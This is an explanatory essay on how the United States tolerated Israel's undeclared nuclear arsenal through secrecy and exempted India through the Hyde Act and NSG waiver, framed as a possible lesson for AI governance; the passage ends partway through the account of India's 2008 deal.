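# Israel's tolerated bomb and India's legal exemption: two ways of accommodating nuclear holdout states, and what they suggest for national AI programs

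## Which rules did Israel and India stand outside?

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, recognizes five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Israel, India and Pakistan are the holdout states because they never joined the treaty. North Korea joined but withdrew in 2003.

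The United States helped write the treaty and has spent decades pressing other governments to keep to it, but it has also found lasting and very different ways to live with Israel's bomb and India's. Israel's arrangement rests on a private understanding with the United States in 1969 and on both governments' silence since. India's rests on a 2006 American law, the Hyde Act, and on a 2008 decision by the main nuclear exporting countries to sell India what they refused to others in its position. Governments could face a similar choice over AI if they ever agree on limits and some national programs stay outside them.

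### The bargain and the date

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, has eleven articles, five of which contain most of the bargain. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help any other state make them (Article I). The other members promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and to accept inspection of their peaceful nuclear work (Article III). In exchange, members keep the right to civil nuclear energy, with a promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how (Article IV). All members, including the nuclear-weapon states, also undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI).

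Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first exploded one in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. Israel has never announced a test, and a bomb finished in 1966 but never exploded would not count. Under the treaty, all three are therefore non-nuclear-weapon states whether or not they have weapons, and they can join only by giving up any they have, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991.

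Moving the date would take an amendment approved by a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member with a seat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections. Even then, the change would bind only the states that ratified it. *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Spring and Dillon, 2006), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, observed that the treaty makes no allowance for de facto nuclear-weapon states and that its central purpose is to stop them from appearing.

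Israel and India did not break the NPT, because a treaty binds only the states that join it and neither did. Members, however, can breach it in their dealings with Israel or India. Article I forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to help any non-nuclear-weapon state towards a bomb, and Article III forbids every member to export nuclear material to any such state without safeguards. Both rules apply whether or not the recipient has signed the treaty.

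So an accommodation can do harm mostly by weakening the expectations and commitments around the treaty, even if the text doesn't change. More than 180 countries gave up the option of nuclear weapons, which Israel and India kept, and they have expectations about what they got in return. Exporters agreed to withhold certain goods but may not keep doing so, and governments wrote penalties into law but may not apply them to friendly countries.

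### What the inspectors see

Safeguards are the IAEA's inspections and bookkeeping, and a country can accept them for all of its peaceful nuclear activities or only some. Comprehensive safeguards apply to nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on a state's territory or under its control anywhere, according to the model agreement quoted in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026). Narrower safeguards cover a particular reactor or shipment. A country with only these can run an inspected power station a few miles from a weapons plant that the inspectors have no right to inspect.

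The NPT requires its non-nuclear members to accept comprehensive safeguards. But as Kerr and Nikitin read Article III, a member that sells to a country outside the treaty need only ensure that safeguards cover what it sold and the nuclear material produced with it. This allowed a holdout to buy civil technology abroad while making bombs at home.

According to Spring and Dillon, Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States added 21 tons of heavy water the following year. The Americans cooperated on the understanding that India would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no international safeguards existed to verify this. India used plutonium from the reactor in the device it exploded in May 1974, which it described as peaceful. *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, a 2008 Arms Control Association article, treats the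 explosion as a breach of India's commitments to both suppliers. India did break its word to them, but it did not violate the NPT.

The exporters responded by forming a group to agree on common criteria. Henry Kissinger, as secretary of state, authorized the secret diplomacy that brought the main suppliers together, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. The group is now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and its *Why was the NSG created?* gives its first name as the "London Club". The IAEA published the group's export guidelines in 1978.

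Those guidelines did not yet require comprehensive safeguards. That requirement came at a meeting in Warsaw on 3 April 1992 and is set out in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) ("full-scope" means comprehensive). Members should not authorize exports of listed nuclear items to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has an agreement in force that puts all the nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities under safeguards. The rule does not cover existing agreements and contracts, and in exceptional cases a member may supply what an existing plant needs to run safely, if safeguards apply to that plant.

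The rule names no country, but it applied almost entirely to the handful of states outside the NPT, because members without nuclear weapons already owed comprehensive safeguards under Article III. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *The History of the NSG* records that the NPT's members endorsed the rule in 1995, at the conference that extended the treaty indefinitely. The non-nuclear members therefore have some reason to see the supply rule as part of what they got in return for making their own promises permanent.

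The rule is still soft because its operative word is "should", the statement sets no penalty, and each government issues its own licenses. It has some strength because the Group works by consensus, which lets one determined member block a change.

### The American statutes

American law is stricter. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the United States to have a formal agreement with a country before selling it reactors or reactor fuel. The U.S. Code lists nine things such an agreement must contain. The second, which matters most here, requires a non-nuclear-weapon state to keep IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities for as long as American supply continues. Another gives the United States the right to take back what it sold if the buyer explodes a nuclear device.

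The president may exempt an agreement from any of section 123's nine requirements on finding that the requirement would be "seriously prejudicial" to American nonproliferation aims or would otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security. An ordinary agreement takes effect after a review period unless Congress enacts a resolution against it, but an exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution in favor. A president therefore cannot excuse a holdout from these requirements without Congress's approval. For India, Congress wrote a separate statute, the Hyde Act, although this exemption procedure already existed.

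Much of this strictness dates from the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, passed four years after India's test. In it, the U.S. Congress called the spread of nuclear explosives a "grave threat" and tightened the Atomic Energy Act. The amendments made comprehensive safeguards a condition of new agreements and added two sections that apply directly to exports.

Section 128 makes comprehensive safeguards a condition of each export license to a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if an older agreement has softer terms. The president can waive the condition, for instance when foreign policy interests, in the words of the U.S. Code, "dictate reconsideration", but Congress has a chance to object. Section 129 ends all nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state if the president finds that it has exploded a nuclear device after 10 March 1978, or that it has done work of direct significance for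 making one and has not made sufficient progress towards stopping. That date excludes India's 1974 explosion but not its 1998 tests. The president may waive this ban too, after submitting the reasons to Congress for sixty days. According to notes in the U.S. Code, a small change in October 2008 means Congress can now block such a waiver only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The act that made this change also approved the agreement with India.

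Two further laws, named after Senators Stuart Symington and John Glenn, deal with aid and arms sales. Both have been part of the Arms Export Control Act since 1994.

The Symington amendment, as currently worded in the U.S. Code, stops economic and military aid to any country that the president determines has delivered or received enrichment equipment, material or technology on or after 4 August 1977. Enrichment makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, taken further, in a bomb. A transfer is exempt if the two countries agreed beforehand to put it under multilateral management, where available, and the recipient agreed to IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear fuel and facilities. The president can continue aid despite a determination by certifying that a cutoff would seriously harm vital American interests and that there are "reliable assurances" that the country will not acquire or develop nuclear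 weapons. Congress then has thirty days to overrule the certification by joint resolution.

The Glenn amendment, which the U.S. Code prints under *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*, has two main parts. One treats reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel, much as Symington treats enrichment, with the same 1977 date and an easier waiver that calls for no assurances about weapons. The other part punishes explosions. If the president determines that a non-nuclear-weapon state has detonated a nuclear device, the United States must at once:

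- end most aid, arms sales and military financing;
- refuse government credit and stop American banks from lending to that government, with exceptions for food and the like;
- oppose loans to it from international lenders and restrict exports.

The president can delay these sanctions once, for thirty days of congressional session, and can waive them only if Congress passes a resolution allowing it. The same part of the law covers transfers of complete weapons, components and secret designs, but the president can waive the sanctions for components and designs without Congress, on grounds of vital American interests. The law takes its definition of a non-nuclear-weapon state from Article IX of the NPT, so the 1967 date also determines which states are liable here.

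India and Pakistan both triggered the sanctions for detonating a nuclear device when they held tests in 1998. In October 1999 Congress authorized the president to waive the sanctions for those two countries by name, and the president used that authority two days later. India therefore shared a written exemption with Pakistan well before it received its exemption for nuclear trade, which Pakistan has never obtained.

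Under both aid laws, the trigger is an event (a transfer or an explosion) rather than possession of a bomb, and the law applies only when the president determines that the event has happened. Israel's reactor was running in the early 1960s and Israel has announced no test, so whether the laws apply to it depends heavily on whether anyone in the White House wants to find out. The Symington waiver gives a president even less reason to find out, because it requires assurances that the country will not acquire nuclear weapons, which no president could sensibly certify for a country that already has them. A president who wants aid to continue will find it easier to make no determination.

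### Tacit tolerance and formal exemption

Israel's route is tacit tolerance, in which the United States leaves a known weapons program alone, without any public decision, as long as its owner keeps it unannounced. India's is formal exemption, in which a written, public change to a rule lets a named state do what the rule forbids to others in its position. In 2006, Spring and Dillon argued for general criteria that any qualifying state could meet. An exemption for a named state, by contrast, gives nothing to a second state that behaves just as well.

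The two routes differ in who decides, and therefore in who is told. A president and a few advisers can settle on tacit tolerance, and each later president renews it by not raising the subject. Congress, allies and the accommodated state's neighbors may have to guess at the arrangement for decades. India's exemption needed votes in both houses of Congress and the consent of all 45 governments then in the NSG. Everyone can read a formal arrangement like this and object to it.

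The two approaches also leave different written records. Tolerance may leave private memoranda but no public text that changes a rule, so the rules Israel stands outside are still written as if they applied to it. An exemption like India's leaves a statute and an amended export policy, with conditions that lawyers can argue over.

The last difference is what each state receives. Israel faces no sanctions over its weapons and little American pressure to give them up, but it does not get reactors, because the 1992 rule still blocks them. India gets nuclear trade. The Congressional Research Service's 2012 report *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* judged that the NSG's decision left nuclear commerce with India almost entirely to individual governments.

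India's and Israel's arsenals are small compared with the American and Russian ones. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that in January 2026 India had about 190 warheads, Israel about 90 and Pakistan around 170. India's arsenal was growing, while Israel's was probably stable. The Israeli figure is the least certain because Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, a policy known as opacity or ambiguity.

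| | Israel | India |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Tacit tolerance | Formal exemption |
| Nuclear tests | None announced | 1974 and 1998 |
| Main dates | Private understanding, 1969 | Hyde Act, December 2006; NSG waiver, 6 September 2008; agreement with the US in force, 6 December 2008 |
| Comprehensive safeguards | No | No |
| Civil nuclear trade with NSG members | Closed, apart from the safety exception | Open since 2008 |
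| Kristensen and Korda's warhead estimate, January 2026 | About 90 | About 190 |

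## How did the United States come to ignore Israel's program?

The private understanding of 1969 grew out of an arms sale. Israel began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958, but the United States did not work out its purpose until December 1960. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson arranged for American teams to visit the site about once a year, but the Israelis were good at hiding their work. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) recounts that Israel reached the nuclear threshold by late 1966 and decided not to test. In January 1968, the State Department's official view was still that Israel had not started a weapons program.

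Since 1965 Israel had also been promising the United States that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, a promise now known as the non-introduction pledge. The two governments had never agreed on what "introduce" meant.

### The argument over a word

In the autumn of 1968 Israel wanted to buy fifty F-4 Phantom jets. The NPT had just opened for signature, and the State and Defense Departments wanted to sell the jets only if Israel halted its nuclear and missile work. Johnson would not approve that condition. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, therefore had to get what he could by negotiating with Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador and later its prime minister.

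Warnke's draft agreement would have let Americans check on Israel's missile sites as well as on Dimona. Rabin rejected it on 8 November. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that Israel had come to buy aircraft, not to "mortgage the sovereignty" of the state. He also objected to the word "inspect", saying that Americans at Dimona were guests who came to "visit". Warnke offered to write "visit" instead. Rabin answered that they already had an agreement on visits, and Warnke pointed out that it covered only Dimona.

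Israeli representatives then appealed to the White House. Within days, Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford told Warnke to drop the draft, according to *The Battle over the NPT*, the National Security Archive's guide to the records of the talks.

On 12 November, Warnke asked Rabin what Israel's existing promise meant. Rabin held that an untested device was not yet a weapon. Warnke replied that the United States had never tested the Hiroshima bomb before using it. He thought a country introduced nuclear weapons once it had all the physical components of one. According to Burr and Cohen's (2014) edition of the documents, Rabin thought it took a test or some official public acknowledgment. According to a Pentagon paper from June 1969, he required both, which would have let Israel test in secret, or announce an untested bomb, without breaking its promise. Under either version of Rabin's position,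 Israel could have an arsenal that it had neither tested nor announced.

Warnke told Cohen years later that Rabin's definition had made him realize that Israel already had the bomb. Some people in the CIA had thought so since 1966, and the agency had told Johnson in the summer of 1968, but nobody had told Warnke or Secretary of State Dean Rusk.

The two men settled the matter by exchanging letters, so that neither had to accept the other's definition. Rabin repeated the pledge and promised that no American aircraft would carry Israeli nuclear weapons. Warnke's letter, excerpted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, gave the American position that "physical possession and control" of nuclear arms would count as introducing them. Warnke added that a breach would be one of the "unusual and compelling circumstances" in which the United States could cancel the sale.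 Rabin telephoned to make sure the letter did not imply Israeli agreement, and Warnke changed a sentence for him.

The first Phantoms were due in September 1969. The next president might have grounds, under the American definition, to stop them before they left the factory.

### The policy review of 1969

Richard Nixon took office in January and was not much attached to the NPT. In February he issued a directive to ratify it, which also forbade officials to plan pressure on other countries to join, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). Morton Halperin, then on the National Security Council staff, remembered that he and a colleague lobbied Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for the treaty. Kissinger told them that any country with major security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere.

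The Pentagon disagreed. Warnke, who had stayed on for a few weeks, warned the new secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, on 15 February that Israel's program was the "single most dangerous phenomenon" in an already dangerous region. He urged another serious attempt to stop it and admitted that this would take heavy pressure. Laird agreed and asked for a high-level meeting. On 11 April, Kissinger instead ordered a formal study, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40), which kept the subject under White House control.

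Very few people knew of it. Kissinger left out the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose job included preventing proliferation, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which conducted the visits to Dimona. Burr and Cohen suggest that he may have feared an alliance between the arms control agency's director and Laird.

The full text of NSSM 40 came out decades later, in a file that opens with *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), a report to Nixon from Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson. Kissinger suggested looking at American choices in three situations: the present, one in which the United States knew that Israel had completed a bomb but the Arab states did not, and one in which the Arab states also knew that Israel was ready to deploy. The review therefore treated secret and public possession as separate problems from the start.

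The State and Defense Departments delivered a joint study at the end of May. They agreed that Israeli nuclear weapons would harm American interests, that Israel should sign the NPT, and that it would probably never give up the ability to build a bomb, since nobody could force Israeli scientists to forget what they knew. They considered leaving Israel alone, persuading it, promising it conventional arms, cutting off arms, offering an American security guarantee, and approaching the Soviet Union about limiting weapons for both sides. A guarantee looked unattractive because it would bind the United States without giving it any control over Israel's actions.

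The main disagreement was over the Phantoms. State saw a contradiction in threatening to withhold them, because an Israel short of conventional weapons would have more reason to hurry towards nuclear ones. The threat would also be hard to defend in public while Arab commandos were attacking Israel, and the Israelis would know that. The United States might also need the same leverage to get Israel to accept a peace settlement. State therefore wanted to start with persuasion and get tougher only if it failed.

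Defense replied that years of persuasion had achieved nothing, a point State conceded in its own paragraphs. Defense argued that Israel would have complete military superiority for at least a year, so delaying deliveries would not endanger it, and that Israeli officers were unlikely to want to trade an assured supply of American aircraft for nuclear missiles. It put the chance of getting assurances without a public confrontation at about 75 percent. Defense did not explain how it reached that figure, but its argument about timing was strong, because the United States could threaten to withhold the jets only until it had delivered them.

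Even the officials who wanted to pressure Israel were willing to accept some kind of hidden program. At a meeting on 26 June, David Packard, Laird's deputy, said the United States could tolerate secret research and development if Israel signed the NPT and promised not to deploy weapons. Under the negotiating plan that followed, American officials were to demand a promise of non-possession, but a footnote allowed them, "for our own internal purposes", to accept anything short of a completed device. The dispute was over how close Israel could come to a usable bomb and whether the United States would enforce that limit.

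Packard wanted to enforce it. On 14 July he wrote to Laird that Nixon had to choose whether to press the Israelis, and that not doing so would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". He added that he and his colleagues had deliberately kept some of their conclusions out of the written material for the president, which is one reason the surviving papers are an incomplete guide to what they thought.

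In a draft dated about 19 July, *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969), Kissinger instead considered asking Israel only to keep its weapons secret. He set out two objections. Knowing what Israel had, delivering the jets anyway and asking only for secrecy would create "an indefensible record" for a government that professed to oppose proliferation. Israel could also let the world find out indirectly without violating any pledge.

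But Kissinger doubted that the United States could control the program or would want to try, and Israel might already have weapons. He thought secrecy was the only thing Washington might get, and he believed it would be enough, because an Israeli bomb would have international consequences only once people knew about it. In the same draft he called public knowledge "almost as dangerous as possession itself".

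The joint study gives this view some support. State and Defense found that Israel's delay in joining the NPT had so far had little effect on countries outside the Middle East, because Israeli officials kept denying that Israel had nuclear weapons. They expected that an open refusal to join would be much worse, and that the Arab states would stay out of the treaty and other countries would follow. But they judged that an operational arsenal would by itself raise the danger of nuclear war in the region, and secrecy could not reduce that danger.

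Burr and Cohen found no evidence of whether the memorandum reached Nixon. It cannot have first turned him against using the jets to exert pressure, because Kissinger had already told Richardson by telephone on 16 July that the president was "leery" of doing so. Nixon's reasons are still unclear. The National Security Archive's *Don't Like That Israel Has the Bomb?* suggests that he found proliferation by close allies tolerable and may have given some Israelis personal assurances before he took office.

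Richardson and Packard still met Rabin on 29 July, but they had nothing to threaten him with. They asked whether Israel would sign the NPT, whether non-introduction meant non-possession, and whether Israel would refrain from producing or deploying its Jericho missile. Rabin answered none of these questions. They also turned down his request to have the first Phantoms a month early.

A month later Rabin said that the subject was difficult so soon before an election. Richardson said that Israel was telling the United States one thing in private and the public another. Rabin replied that there were no secrets in Israel's democratic system. He proposed to leave the matter to Prime Minister Golda Meir, who was coming to Washington in September.

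### Nixon and Meir

Before Meir arrived, the State Department told Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". It advised him to ask her to sign the NPT and to promise that Israel would not possess nuclear weapons or deploy missiles. On 26 September 1969 Nixon and Meir talked alone in the Oval Office while Kissinger was in another meeting.

Researchers have found no record in either country's archives of what Nixon and Meir said. Nixon told the American ambassador in Tel Aviv, Walworth Barbour, that he had dictated one. Barbour and Joseph Sisco, the State Department's senior Middle East official, tried to see it, but Kissinger wrote on a memorandum about their request that Nixon had never dictated a record. Meir refused all her life to quote the conversation. Rabin wrote in his memoirs that the understandings were informal and unrecorded. The Washington Times (2009) noted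 that no single document describes the accord.

The best evidence is in Kissinger's later memoranda to Nixon. In one he reminded the president of having told Meir that the main American concern was that Israel "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons or undertake a nuclear test program". Kissinger had not been in the room, but he was writing to someone who had, and Nixon could have corrected him. Historians combine this line with what the two governments did afterwards to infer four terms:

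- Israel would not test a nuclear weapon, which Kissinger's sentence covers directly.
- Israel would not declare that it had one. This follows from the word "visible" and fits Rabin's definition of the year before.
- Israel would do nothing else to make its weapons visible. The evidence here is mostly conduct, such as Israel's care to avoid any public display of nuclear capability in the 1973 war.
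- The United States, in return, would stop pressing Israel over the NPT and its weapons. The evidence for this comes from the following months.

Much remains unknown, including whether Meir told Nixon outright that Israel had the bomb. Cohen and Burr think she probably acknowledged a weapons capability, tacitly or explicitly, but they call this informed speculation. Nixon told a television interviewer in 1992 that he had known for certain about Israel's bomb, but would not reveal his source.

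Nixon and Meir probably did not settle everything that day, either. In October Nixon approved a message asking Meir to make "a vigorous personal effort" to win her cabinet over to the NPT. He may still have hoped for a signature, or wanted the request on file. Either way, the arrangement was probably looser in September 1969 than it later became.

Nuclear weapons deter only those who know about them, so the terms seemed to weaken Israel's deterrent. Rabin had told Warnke in 1968 that nuclear weapons served their purpose only if they were publicly acknowledged. But Kissinger had seen that Israel could keep its promise and still deter its neighbors by letting them learn indirectly what it had, which is how opacity has worked ever since.

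### Closing the file

Rabin answered the three questions from July. He told Kissinger that Israel would not become a nuclear power, would not deploy strategic missiles until at least 1972, and would leave the decision on the NPT to the government formed after the election. Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons. Rabin said only that his government preferred its own wording.

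Rabin gave Richardson the formal reply on 15 October. It defined introduction as "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country", which Rabin said followed the language of the NPT. Richardson told Nixon that the reply did not directly answer what they had asked.

Kissinger argued that the reply put Israel privately on record as promising to remain a non-nuclear-weapon state as the treaty defined one, which sounded like the treaty's central obligation. But because that definition depends on whether a state has exploded a nuclear device, Israel could build any number of bombs and still keep the promise on paper. Kissinger, who had worried in July about an indefensible record, told Nixon that the formula would put on "our internal record a rationale for standing down".

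Other officials did not know the argument was over. In January 1970 Sisco and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were still urging the government to press Israel on the NPT. On 23 February Rabin went alone to see Kissinger and told him that, in light of Nixon's talk with Meir, Israel had "no intention to sign". He also wanted an assurance that Washington would not link the treaty to arms sales. Kissinger was noncommittal and promised to pass the message to the president.

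Rabin's message is the strongest evidence that Israel believed it had a bargain. He cited the September meeting as the reason for refusing the treaty, and the White House did not contradict him.

The visits to Dimona ended at about the same time. The last team went in July 1969 and reported that Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination. Its members also blamed their own government, which they believed would not support a real inspection in which they could ask pertinent questions. The White House then decided to stop the visits but did not tell the officials who arranged them. As late as June 1970, Robert Munn, on the State Department's Israel desk, was trying to schedule another. Laird later recalled that Kissinger kept the proposal away from the senior review group because he feared being outvoted.

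When the visits to Dimona ended, American officials lost an imperfect source of information. They also no longer faced the awkward possibility that a team would have to report something suspicious and someone in Washington would have to decide what to do about it.

### How later governments kept silent

In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about Israel's program. The CIA was willing to say it believed Israel had already produced nuclear weapons, and State Department officials debated whether to go as far. They chose a much vaguer answer because, according to an internal memorandum, a plain statement "would have the effect of fact" if it leaked and would cause serious political trouble in the Middle East and among allies. According to Cohen and Burr, the exchange was part of a classified hearing, so the department was unwilling to confirm Israel's bomb to Congress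 even in secret.

A harder test came on 22 September 1979, when an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light between South Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces such a flash. Suspicion fell on Israel, South Africa or both. If Israel was responsible, it had broken the first term of the understanding and exposed itself to sanctions under the Glenn amendment, passed two years earlier.

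President Carter's White House convened a panel of scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They reported in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, although they could not rule one out. Their main reason was that the readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed in a way they did not expect from a distant explosion. A small meteoroid striking the satellite might have thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. American aircraft had also searched for radioactive debris and found none.

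Many government scientists were unconvinced. The Naval Research Laboratory analyzed underwater sound signals and concluded that they were consistent with a nuclear explosion near the Prince Edward Islands. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that there was a growing belief among "our scientists" that Israel had carried out a test. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright reexamined the underwater signals and traces of radioactive iodine found in the thyroids of Australian sheep soon after the flash, and argued that both were evidence of an explosion.

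The evidence now leans towards a test, and Israel is the leading suspect, but the public record contains no proof of who carried it out. Leonard Weiss, who helped write the nonproliferation laws of the 1970s as an aide to Senator John Glenn, has accused the US government of covering up an Israeli test. Carter had reasons to welcome an innocent explanation, because a finding against Israel would have upset his Middle East diplomacy and raised the question of sanctions. But the panel had real doubts about the sensors, and Carter's motive does not show that anyone dictated its conclusion.

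Later presidents put part of the understanding on paper. Adam Entous reported in *The New Yorker* in June 2018 that Bill Clinton, George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump had each signed a secret letter to Israel. Clinton's letter was connected to Israel's participation in the 1998 Wye River peace talks, and it promised that American arms control efforts would not detract from Israel's deterrent. According to Entous, the letters did not mention nuclear weapons, but Israeli officials read them as a promise not to press Israel to give up its arsenal while it faced existential threats.

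The letters suggest that Israel did not think the 1969 understanding renewed automatically. Entous reported that Israeli officials sought a signature from Trump's White House within weeks of the inauguration. Because the text is secret and his account relies largely on unnamed officials, outsiders cannot tell how far, if at all, the letters bind the United States.

Lower-ranking officials are required to keep silent about Israel's program. On 6 September 2012 the Department of Energy issued a classification bulletin, WPN-136, "Guidance on Release of Information Relating to the Potential for an Israeli Nuclear Capability". The department has released it with nearly all of the text blacked out, but the title shows that the government gives its employees instructions on the subject. People with security clearances can lose them, and their jobs, for disclosing classified information. In 1969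 a handful of men kept the secret by not telling others, but the bulletin applies to people who may never have heard of Meir's visit.

### Why silence keeps aid flowing

American aid to Israel comes to about $3.8 billion a year under an agreement signed in 2016. The Symington and Glenn amendments could in principle stop most of it, but only once a president has determined that a forbidden transfer or explosion took place. Official silence helps presidents to avoid that step in the following way:

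1. The laws set no deadline for a determination and do not oblige the president to go looking for evidence.
2. Any evidence that the government holds is likely to be classified. Officials may not discuss it in public, so members of Congress who ask about it get no official statement to build a case on.
3. Without a determination, aid continues as usual and the president needs no waiver.

A president could admit that Israel has nuclear weapons without being obliged to cut off any aid, because possession alone triggers neither amendment and Israel probably acquired much of its equipment before 1977. The legal trouble would come from follow-up questions about when Israel bought or replaced its equipment and what happened in September 1979. As long as the US government will not confirm that there is a program, it does not have to discuss the program's history.

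Some critics allege that the government keeps silent to evade the aid laws. The researcher Grant Smith sued in 2016 on roughly these grounds, citing the Energy Department's bulletin. The courts dismissed the case because he lacked standing, without deciding whether the aid was lawful. The visible part of the bulletin gives no reason for the secrecy, so it cannot show whether evading the laws was the motive.

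The older documents give diplomatic reasons for the silence. Kissinger wanted to prevent an international reaction to an Israeli bomb, and in 1975 the State Department feared the effect of a leak on the Middle East and on American allies. The aid laws may well have given later presidents another reason to say nothing, but they cannot explain how the silence began, because Congress did not pass the Symington amendment until 1976.

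## How was India's exemption negotiated, and what does it say?

India hoped to buy reactors and uranium abroad, but foreign companies could sell them only with export licenses from their governments. Staying silent about its weapons could not have gotten India those sales, and everyone already knew about its 1998 tests. Between July 2005 and December 2008, India and the United States worked through the obstacles in American law, India's arrangements with the inspectors, and the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

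### The promises of 2005 and the plan of 2006

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the bargain in Washington on 18 July 2005. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" that should enjoy the same benefits as other such states. The phrase avoided the NPT's own term, nuclear-weapon state. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to change international rules. Singh promised that India would:

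- separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, declare the civil ones to the IAEA and accept safeguards on them;
- sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for the civil facilities;
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests;
- work towards a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons;
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that lacked it;
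- bring its export controls into line with those of the NSG and a similar group for missiles.

The statement changed no law, but the Hyde Act and the NSG waiver later repeated most of this list. Much of it required little of India. *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' plan for separating the facilities, counted the last four promises as already fulfilled. India did not promise to limit its arsenal or to stop making plutonium for it. According to the plan, both governments had agreed that the purpose was "not to constrain India's strategic programme".

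Under the plan, agreed in March 2006, India offered safeguards on 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building. Four of these already had safeguards, and the two that Russia was supplying at Kudankulam would have had them anyway. The new concession was therefore the other eight, small Indian-built reactors that India would open to inspectors by 2014. By India's count, the share of its power reactor capacity under safeguards would rise from 19 to 65 percent.

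India kept the other eight power reactors outside inspection, along with its fast breeder reactors (which can make more plutonium than they consume), its enrichment plants and most of its reprocessing. It also kept "the sole right" to decide which future reactors were civilian. A facility that did no military work would still stay off the civilian list if it stood inside a larger strategic site. The uninspected reactors could keep supplying the public electricity grid, and the Congressional Research Service questioned whether the plan would really separate civilian from military work. India did agree to shut CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor that had produced the plutonium for its 1974 explosion. It also put nine research institutions on the civilian list that the plan described as "safeguards-irrelevant", including a mathematics institute and a cancer center.

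In return, the United States promised to help India build up a fuel reserve to last the lifetime of its reactors, and to call together friendly suppliers if deliveries stopped. India promised permanent safeguards on its civil facilities but reserved the right to take "corrective measures", which it did not define, if foreign fuel ran out. The Congressional Research Service suggested that India might want the reserve in case suppliers cut it off after another nuclear test.

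### The Hyde Act and the 123 agreement

Bush signed the Hyde Act on 18 December 2006. It let him exempt an agreement with India from the requirement of comprehensive safeguards once he had certified that seven conditions were met. According to the Congressional Research Service, these included a credible separation plan, the IAEA's approval of an inspection agreement, and "substantial progress" towards an Additional Protocol. India also had to support efforts to halt the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. Several conditions required only effort, so India could meet them before any treaty or protocol was in force.

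Congress also made American nuclear trade with India conditional on the NSG agreeing by consensus to an exception. This gave a veto to every other supplier, including governments that had campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades.

Under the act, American nuclear trade with India would still end if India exploded another device, unless the president intervened. Congress also reserved a final vote on the agreement.

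That agreement is called the 123 agreement, after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Negotiators held five rounds of talks between June 2006 and July 2007, according to an Indian fact sheet published by Outlook India. The agreement requires safeguards on whatever America supplies, and on nuclear material produced with it, for as long as India has the supplies or the material. It also lets India reprocess American-supplied fuel if India builds a new safeguarded plant for the purpose and agrees on procedures with Washington. The two governments agreed on those procedures in 2010.

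Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, explained that the United States kept its right to end cooperation if India conducted another nuclear test, but that the two governments would consult first. India wanted to be able to argue that it had tested only because China or Pakistan had done so.

### Singh's gamble and the inspection agreement

The deal then stalled in India for almost a year. Singh's coalition needed the votes of the Communists and other left-wing parties, which opposed closer ties with the United States and threatened to bring down the government if it went to the IAEA's board.

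David Mulford, the American ambassador, met Singh alone in late June 2008. He recalls in *Forging Trust with India* (Mulford 2024) that he urged Singh to get the approval of the IAEA and the NSG at once, even though Congress might not have time to vote before Bush left office. If Congress failed to act, he argued, India would have kept its side of the bargain and other countries could start selling to it. French and Russian companies would win the first contracts, and Congress would be under great pressure not to leave American companies behind. Mulford concedes that this advice had a "somewhat Machiavellian twist" for the government he represented.

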